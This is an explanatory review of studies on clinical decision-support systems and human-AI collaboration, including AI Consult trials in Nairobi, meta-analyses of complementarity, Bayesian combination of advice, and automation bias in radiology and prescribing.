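*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) tested computer-based teaching as a replacement for computer advice. In the study of 12,506 patients at two hospitals, doctors with forms and computer advice did better than doctors with forms alone. Doctors with forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who received advice on each patient.

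The results were weaker when researchers ran a randomised trial. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) searched the literature up to 2003 and found only one eligible trial of the effect on patients. The trial had 5,193 patients and compared unaided doctors with three groups that used different combinations of decision support. The aided groups admitted clearly fewer patients to hospital, 34.2% to 38.5% compared with 42.8% for unaided doctors. Sensitivity was 42.4% to 47.9% with support and 28.4% without it, at a specificity of about 96% in every arm. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, partly because the trial randomised clusters of patients instead of individuals. The trial gave no evidence that decision support changed how many appendices burst or how many operations were unnecessary, the two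 outcomes that had improved markedly in the earlier studies.

### Why the programs helped

These trials suggest four ways a program can help its user, and only the last depends on the program's answer being right for the patient in question. A structured form makes the doctor ask about every important symptom. Feedback shows doctors which of their diagnoses were wrong. A list of diagnoses can remind them of a disease they had overlooked, as QMR's list seems to have done. Finally, the program may weigh the findings better than the doctor. In the 1986 study, adding the computer to the form raised accuracy by 8 points, but the teaching package's success suggests that doctors could have achieved much of this gain through teaching, without advice on each patient.

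The surgeon Graham Sutton drew the harsher conclusion that programs using Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, where it was right in 48% to 59% of cases and the doctors in 65%. Lower accuracy does not establish that the program had no use, because it might still have caught cases that the doctors missed. Sutton argues better in a review from the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, accepting that patients did better when the system arrived but attributing much of the effect to structured data collection and feedback. Sutton recommends that future work concentrate on those.

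Liu and colleagues partly agreed with this. They estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program, though the estimate depends on their assumptions. But they found signs that the programs' errors differed from the doctors'. In 13 studies that compared them directly, the programs had 38% fewer false positives than unaided doctors and perhaps a third more false negatives. Liu and colleagues therefore thought the programs could help to confirm appendicitis but not to rule it out.

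Their review also helps explain why the same kind of program could look excellent in Leeds and poor in Scotland. They measured performance as the odds that a program flags an ill patient, divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. This ratio was about three times as high when developers evaluated their own program as when independent researchers did, and about eight times as high at the hospital where the program was built as at other hospitals.

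People also have to keep using a program for it to help them. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain: implementation difficulties in the North Western Region*, found that of seven English health districts that introduced the system in 1987, only two were still using it routinely after a year.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language-model assistant on a similar scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The first version of the assistant, called AI Consult, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

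The second version reads the notes as the clinician writes them. When the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model returns one of three signals. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that they must read and acknowledge before continuing, but they can still reject the advice. Penda first tried giving the advice when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

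*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the decision-support tool AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits, respectively. The share of that group's visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that the clinicians were learning from the tool.

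The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters judged care from the written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. Several of the researchers worked for Penda, which built the tool, or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

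*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

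After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the failure rate was higher with the tool. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics (one clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it), so the raw rates partly compare patients at different clinics. The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence of benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any effect probably lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

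In the expert ratings, the tool's users again did better, with about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no improvement in several more specific measures, including the use of antibiotics for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

The clinicians' response to the alerts may explain part of the gap. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28.4%. If these ratings are right, the clinics lost much of the model's potential benefit because clinicians relied on it too little.

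The trial also had little room to show a benefit. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions or deaths would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the kind of case such a trial might count. A clinical officer named Njeri heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a tool could prevent a few serious errors without visibly changing the treatment failure rate.

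### How current models compare with doctors

In the 1980s, the program and its users were about equally accurate. On difficult written cases, language models are now far more accurate than physicians. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of AI against human experts and includes diagnostic reasoning among the tasks on which AI has overtaken them. Its main example is a 2025 experiment by Nori and colleagues on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A system that coordinated several language-model roles diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

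We can infer little about ordinary practice from the size of this gap. The journal chooses unusually hard cases, and the physicians were generalists who could not search the internet or ask a colleague as they normally would. Someone had also already examined the patient and recorded the findings. But these conditions are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference, and models have improved since 2025. AI Consult used GPT-4o, an older model that Penda chose partly because it answered quickly. A current model might therefore do better than the Nairobi trials suggest, although it would not help clinicians who ignored its advice.

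### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Experiments on people working with AI extend beyond medicine. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields, most of them using older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely new studies.

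To combine tests with different scales, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and c is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. If people working alone average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means people with AI average about 65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would then do better than about 70% of people without it.

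Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI to people working alone, and then to whichever did better in each experiment, the people alone or the AI alone. A positive result in the second comparison would mean that people and AI did better together than either did alone, which is called complementarity.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
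| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) |

The first 2026 figure pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The second pools only 171, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone.

One experiment can produce both results. Suppose people alone score 60, the AI alone scores 69, and people with the AI score 65, again with a standard deviation of 10. Then g for people with the AI is about 0.5 compared with people alone and about −0.4 compared with the AI alone. The people gained from the advice, but they rejected or worsened enough of the AI's answers to score below it.

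The second comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because each average contains some chance error and the higher of two averages tends to be one that chance has pushed up. This matters most when people and AI are about equally good. It probably does not account for the whole shortfall, since both analyses found one and the 2026 figure was still −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

### Relative ability

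In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were at the task. When the people were better, AI did not help them much. To see why, suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a system is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, they disagree on 44 of every 100 questions, and the system is right on 32 of those. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the system in half of the disagreements is right on 70% of the questions, which is 10 points better than the user alone and 10 points worse than the system.

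If the abilities are reversed, with the user right on 80% and the system on 60%, the same habit again gives 70%, 10 points worse than the user alone. Users can beat both only if they accept the system's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In the first case, where the system is stronger, a user who rejected all the wrong advice would still have to accept more than 62.5% of the right advice to beat the system. A user who accepted half of the wrong advice would have to accept more than 81% of the right advice. Complementarity is therefore hard to achieve with a much stronger system. Clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed also found this hard.

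Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. These comparisons cannot show what caused the difference, because the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in many other ways. The researchers also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

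### Limits of an automated review

AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, selected 2,403 based on their abstracts, and accepted 420 after trying to read the full papers. They then extracted the scores and calculated the effect sizes. A new run can add recent experiments without a team of researchers starting again, but a mistake at an early stage affects every later stage.

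The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check random samples of 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers, and two models can misread a paper in the same way.

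The analysis has other limits that a manual review would share. Chance explains less than a tenth of the variation in results between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The analysis also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality. It includes only peer-reviewed papers and, because peer review takes time, probably contains few experiments with the newest models.

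### Giving a person advice and keeping a person

The first comparison helps show whether to give people advice when they are going to make the decision anyway. On average, people with AI do better than people without it. The same was true of most groups in the medical trials, though patients' health improved less clearly than doctors' decisions did.

The second comparison bears on whether to keep a person in the decision when the system could make it alone. The average result favors leaving the person out. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every answer from a system more accurate than the doctor may be making its decisions less accurate, even though the doctor decides more accurately with the system than without it. The usual evidence for such a system is that doctors improve when they use it, but this does not show that doctors improve the system's answers.

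This does not mean that hospitals should remove the doctor. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured the AI alone, and those used tasks that it could do alone. The experimenters also learned from the results whether the person or the AI was better, whereas a hospital has to find out in advance which is better for its own patients. In much of medicine, the system depends on a person for its information. AI Consult read only what the clinical officers typed, so it could not have examined the infant whose heart Njeri listened to.

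## How to combine the system's advice with one's own judgement

When a system's advice differs from the user's opinion, the user can keep the opinion, adopt the advice or settle somewhere in between. The user can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much weight to give the advice if they know how often the system errs and how much of its evidence they have already considered. In experiments, people tend to give advice too little weight, and they can also count the same evidence twice.

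### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, then consults the system from the example of 1,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%. How far the doctor should move depends on the likelihood ratio of the answer, which is how often the system gives that answer for ill patients divided by how often it gives it for healthy ones. It answers "yes" for 75% of the ill and 15% of the healthy, a ratio of 5. It answers "no" for 25% of the ill and 85% of the healthy, a ratio of 0.29. Bayes' rule then gives

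odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio.

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. A "yes" from the system raises the odds to 2.14, a chance of about 68%, and a "no" lowers them to 0.13, a chance of about 11%.

In that example, 10% of all the patients were ill, compared with 36% of those the system flagged. The doctor should not simply adopt the 36% figure, because it describes the average flagged patient, and the doctor already had reason to think this patient's risk was well above average.

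If the system reports a calibrated probability, its odds already include the base rate, and so do the doctor's. One of the two has to come out:

combined odds = doctor's odds × system's odds / base-rate odds.

If the base rate of an illness is 20%, a doctor's estimate of 30% and a system's estimate of 80% combine to about 87%. The result is higher than either estimate because both are above the base rate, so both are evidence of illness. Averaging them would give 55%. This calculation assumes that the doctor and the system have different evidence, which is often untrue.

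### Abstention as evidence

An abstention is also evidence if the system abstains at different rates for ill and healthy patients. It might abstain more often for ill patients because the disease makes their scans harder to read. Suppose it abstains for 40% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones, and its sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 85% apply only to the cases it answers.

| System's response | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Likelihood ratio | Doctor moves from 30% to |
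|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 45% | 11.25% | 4.0 | 63% |
| "No" | 15% | 63.75% | 0.24 | 9% |
| Abstains | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 41% |

The doctor should therefore become more worried when the system abstains. If they would order a test at a 35% risk, the abstention alone is reason enough to order it. The abstentions also lower the likelihood ratio of a "yes" from 5 to 4, because the system abstains more often for ill patients. A doctor who used the sensitivity and specificity for answered cases without accounting for the abstentions would overestimate the risk after a "yes".

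If the system abstains equally often in both groups, the doctor should stay at 30%. The reason for the abstention also matters. A server failure has nothing to do with the patient's health, and an abstention caused by a blurred scan adds little if the doctor has already taken the blur into account.

### Double counting

Two independent opinions can be much stronger evidence than one. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and a system that each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the system only repeated the doctor's reading, the chance would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who believed it was 83.1% would be counting the same evidence twice.

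Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the doctor put the chance of illness at about 10% before a blood test came back positive. The test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is how the doctor reached 30%. Suppose also that the system uses the same test and, among patients who test positive, answers "yes" for 90% of the ill and 60% of the healthy. These invented rates are compatible with the system having an overall sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 85%.

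This doctor already knows the test was positive, so the likelihood ratio for a "yes" is 90/60, or 1.5. A "yes" should raise their estimate from 30% to 39%, far short of the 68% they would reach by treating the advice as independent. A "no" has a ratio of 10/40, or 0.25, and should lower their estimate to just under 10%, slightly below the 11% they would reach by ignoring the overlap. In this example, the shared evidence makes a "yes" much less informative, but a "no" is still strong evidence because the system gave it despite the positive test.

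### Private information

The user may also have information the system lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloudy area on a chest X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely. A system given only the image cannot take the cough into account, so the radiologist should combine this information with the system's advice.

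Occasionally the user should ignore the advice because of a fact the system doesn't know. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trips to the cinema until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Campagner and colleagues describe such cases as relatively uncommon, but users can abuse the exception by treating every small peculiarity of a case as a reason to ignore the advice.

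### Numerical estimates

Some advice is a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Suppose the user's and the system's estimates are both right on average, with errors that have standard deviations (spreads) of σᵤ and σₛ and a correlation of ρ. If the user gives the system a weight of w and their own estimate a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²σᵤ² + w²σₛ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσᵤσₛ.

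The weight that makes this smallest is

w = (σᵤ² − ρσᵤσₛ) / (σᵤ² + σₛ² − 2ρσᵤσₛ).

If the user's errors have a spread of 10, the system's have a spread of 12, and the correlation between them is 0.3, then the best weight on the system's advice, w, is 64/172, or about 0.37. The combined estimate has a spread of about 8.7, so the user gains from the advice even though the system is less accurate than they are.

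As the correlation rises, the system's advice should get less weight, and at 10/12, or about 0.83, it should get none. Above that point the formula gives a negative weight, which means the user should move away from the advice. This is rarely sensible in practice, because it requires knowing the correlation precisely.

The exact weight often matters little. In this example, a plain average has a spread of 8.9, close to the best possible 8.7, and it beats the user alone at any correlation below 0.65. The weight matters more when one side is much better. If the system's spread is 5 instead of 12, the best weight for it is 0.89, which gives a combined spread of 4.9. A user who gives it a weight of only 0.3 has a spread of 7.6.

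Amin and colleagues worked out when users who mistake all advice for independent evidence still gain from it. They measure overlap by λ, the share of the system's information that the user already has. If λ is below one half, these users gain from any system. If it is higher, they gain only when

τₛ > (τ₀ + τᵤ)(2λ − 1),

where τₛ is the precision of the system's information (one divided by its error variance), τᵤ the precision of the user's, and τ₀ the precision of what anyone would know before seeing the case. If τ₀ and τᵤ are equal and two thirds of the system's information is shared, the system must be at least two thirds as precise as the user to help. Once it is about 1.1 times as precise, it does better alone than the user does with it. A user who allowed correctly for the overlap could never lose by seeing the advice.

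In this model, the overlap between the system's information and the user's changes when the system gets a new source or when the user starts to pay attention to different things. Improving the system does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new version draws more information from the same records, about the same share of it will be familiar to the user.

Users seldom know how accurate a system is on their own cases, since outcomes may take a long time to arrive, but they can quickly learn how closely its estimates follow their own. Byun and Wilder base a cautious rule on this. The user subtracts the part of the system's estimate that could be predicted from their own, then adjusts their estimate by a small fraction of the remainder. If the user's errors and the system's overlap little enough to meet the earlier condition (γ < δ × n), a small enough adjustment is sure to reduce the user's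 average error.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure the weight people give to advice with the judge-adviser design. Participants make an estimate, such as the distance between two cities, see an adviser's estimate, and then give a final one. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who first says 100 km, receives the advice 140 and settles on 112 has given it a weight of 0.3.

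*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested the advice was poor, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested the advice was good. The description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight, and participants' age and gender made no difference.

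If the adviser is as good as the participant and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. In that case, people usually give neutral advice too little weight. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. But for the slightly weaker system in the example above, a weight of 0.37 is right. More worryingly, Bailey and colleagues found that the weight people give advice depends on how the adviser is described, and that description may be wrong.

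The average weight people give to advice can also hide differences between individuals. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 judgements from 49 such studies, distinguishing between people who ignored the advice, adopted it completely or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. Few adopted it completely.

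These differences matter because averaging cancels some of the errors, while choosing does not. In the example with spreads of 10 and 12, a user who always gives the system a weight of 0.37 has a spread of 8.7. A user who instead adopts the system's estimate at random 37% of the time gives it the same average weight but has a spread of 10.8. That is worse than the spread of 10 the user would have without the system. Choosing works only for people who can tell which estimate is better in each case.

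### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This happened even when the model forecast better than they did. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

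These findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen one err. People may view algorithms favourably at first and then judge the algorithms' mistakes more harshly than their own.

In a more recent forecasting experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave nearly the same average weight to advice from a personal AI (0.41) as to advice from a human expert (0.44). When they saw recommendations from both a personal and an "enterprise" AI, they still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight.

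Neither aversion nor appreciation is a mistake in itself. Campagner and colleagues point out that aversion helps users resist wrong advice when their own judgement is right, while appreciation helps them accept correct advice when they are wrong. Whether a given weight on the advice is too low depends on the system and the user.

### The radiologist experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured how professionals combine advice with their own evidence. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five specialist chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

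The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and received only the image. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient who had one 85% of the time, a higher rate than 78% of the radiologists achieved. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached 88%.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's advice moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the reference diagnoses. With the advice, they did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other in the average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, moved their probabilities 4% closer to the reference diagnoses.

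To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to radiologists who had judged the same patient with and without advice:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

Ideal users would have b and d equal to 1, and would use the AI's likelihood ratio given everything they already knew. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the AI's likelihood ratio did not depend on the radiologist's own evidence. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its advice as independent of their own evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

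If the doctor in the earlier example behaved this way, a "yes" would raise their estimate from 30% to about 42%, and a "no" would lower it to about 26%. The correct estimates are 68% and 11% with independent evidence, and 39% and just under 10% with the shared blood test. With the shared test, the two mistakes nearly cancel after a "yes", but after a "no" the doctor's estimate is still far too high.

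Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone cannot make advice harmful, because a user who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Ignoring the overlap between the advice and what the user already knows can move the user in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients, and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this is evidence for the abnormality. But if the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives a probability of 60% when such a shadow is present, then 30% is evidence against it.

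Agarwal and colleagues estimate that advice pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5% of cases, and that the radiologists' accuracy fell then. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates in response, but they would have lowered them if they had allowed for the overlap.

Distrust probably does not explain the low weight the radiologists gave the AI's advice, since only 16% of them called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference either. They had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output, but they received no feedback that would have shown them when to trust it. The reference diagnoses were expert opinions rather than confirmed diseases, although the results held when the reference was defined in several other ways. The experiment is good evidence about trained professionals using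 an unfamiliar image classifier, but weaker evidence about people who have used a system for years or about language models that explain their answers.

### Learning what a system's confidence means

Users could correct for a poorly calibrated system if they learned what its confidence figures meant. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct.

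The numbers of dots were equal, so only the confidence figure was useful. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence differed. In the overconfident version, a stated 75% meant roughly an even chance of being right. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
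|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

A perfect judge would have been right 97% of the time. Most people learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, but 44% of those in the reversed group never did much better than chance. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for v, the participant's belief that the AI is right when it states a confidence of c:

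log(v/(1 − v)) = trust + sensitivity × log(c/(1 − c)).

Someone who takes the AI's confidence figures at face value has a trust of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The participants started with a trust of about 0.6, so they thought the AI was right about 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 50%. With the overconfident AI, their trust fell to −1.9. In the reversed group, the people who learned developed a negative sensitivity, while the others came to ignore the AI's confidence.

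These results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable because participants saw 50 similar cases in one session and got feedback after each. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere. The participants also had no useful evidence of their own, so the experiment does not test whether people can learn to allow for overlap.

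Without such training, people may trust a system's stated confidence uncritically. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that participants accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong, and that low confidence led them to reject accurate ones. A system's ability to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones can therefore matter as much as its accuracy. Research presented at UC Irvine (2025) identified conditions under which a less accurate AI improves human decisions more than a more accurate one, because its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

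### Working rules

Users rarely have time to calculate likelihood ratios, but the mathematics and the experiments suggest some habits.

Users should judge the case and write down a probability or an estimate before they look at the advice. They need an independent opinion to combine with the system's, and it is hard to reconstruct one after seeing the advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice were less willing to leave a question unanswered, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Judging first also has a drawback. People in judge-adviser experiments tend to cling to their first estimates, so users may give the advice too little weight. Only trials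 can show whether judging first reduces errors in practice.

Users should also ask for the system's record on similar cases, showing how often it answered "yes", answered "no" and abstained, separately for people who turned out to have the condition and people who did not. Overall accuracy or an impressive description cannot replace these figures, and Bailey and colleagues' results show how easily descriptions sway people. If possible, the record should include how users did with the system's help. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that nobody can measure the gain from people and a system working together until the outcomes are known, so past results on the same task are part of the evidence available at the time of a decision. An update to the system can make that record out of date.

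If the advice is a number and the record gives no reason to prefer the user's estimate or the system's, users should average the two. In the example with spreads of 10 and 12, averaging was nearly as good as using the ideal weight and much better than choosing one estimate at random.

Finally, users should consider what information the system lacked. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the clinical history improved the radiologists' judgements, but the AI had no access to it. A radiologist therefore had good reason to adjust the AI's probability to account for a patient's cough, but much less reason to become more certain when the AI detected a shadow the radiologist had also seen on the X-ray.

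## How often people follow wrong advice

Wrong advice makes a decision worse only when the user follows it and would otherwise have been right. This happens often in experiments, usually most among inexperienced users. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking "automation bias". The harm in practice depends on how often the system is wrong and how often users then follow it, and few studies have measured both.

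### Measuring over-reliance

The simplest measure is how often users agree with the system, but it shows little about whether the advice helped them. In the earlier example, a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the system on 80%, with independent errors. Suppose two such users answer the same 100 questions, first alone and then with the system's advice. Each disagrees with the system on 44 questions and changes answers only among those. The system is right on 32 of the 44.

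| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from a wrong answer to right advice (32 chances) | 16 | 12 |
| Switches from a right answer to wrong advice (12 chances) | 4 | 8 |
| Agrees with the system in the end | 76 | 76 |
| Right in the end | 72 | 64 |

Both users end up agreeing with the system 76 times, but the first gains 12 right answers from it and the second gains 4.

Counting only agreement with wrong advice is better but still misleading. The first user ends up agreeing with 12 of the system's 20 wrong answers, an apparent over-reliance rate of 60%. But the user had already made the same mistake alone on 8 of those questions, so the advice did harm only on the other 4.

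*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, nearly half of which used a pair of measures that avoid this problem. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps their own answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. The first user scores 50% on relative AI reliance and 67% on relative self-reliance, and the second scores 38% and 33%.

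Both measures require a record of what the user thought before seeing the advice. Experimenters who worry that asking for a first answer will make people stick to it can instead have people judge similar cases without advice. This shows the average effect of wrong advice, but not which individual answers changed because of it. Several prominent experiments neither recorded first answers nor included cases without advice.

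A record that a user changed their answer after seeing advice does not show why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output said that sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they just trusted it more than themselves.

### False alerts and missing alerts

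Users make a commission error when they act on a false alert and an omission error when they overlook a problem because no alert came. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, since the user has no alert to question.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing program. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them. For three patients the program gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three it flagged the dangerous drug, and for the last three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

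| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The experimenters had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check each one against the program's built-in drug reference. Many evidently did not check, or did not understand what they read. But the first column shows that the students also missed about half of the dangerous drugs when they had no alerts, so the program's failure accounts for only 28.7 of the 77.8 percentage points. Without that comparison, all 77.8 points might have been attributed to automation bias.

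*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar result among specialists. Taib and colleagues had 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers chose images on which the AI made unusually many errors, but they compared the same readers on the same images.

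The result for the either-flag rule in the earlier example of 1,000 patients depends on the doctor still finding the same cases after the system arrives. The system misses 25 of the 100 ill patients, and the doctor finds 20 of those. If the doctor's sensitivity on these patients fell by the same proportion as in Taib and colleagues' study, the doctor would find only 11, and the pair would miss 14 patients instead of 5. The doctor alone misses 20, so the system would still help, but it would add 6 detected cases instead of 15.

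False alarms can mislead readers of medical scans too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

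### Wrong suggestions and experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found that experience gave less protection against wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the experimenters had set but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

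Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 19.8% when they were wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

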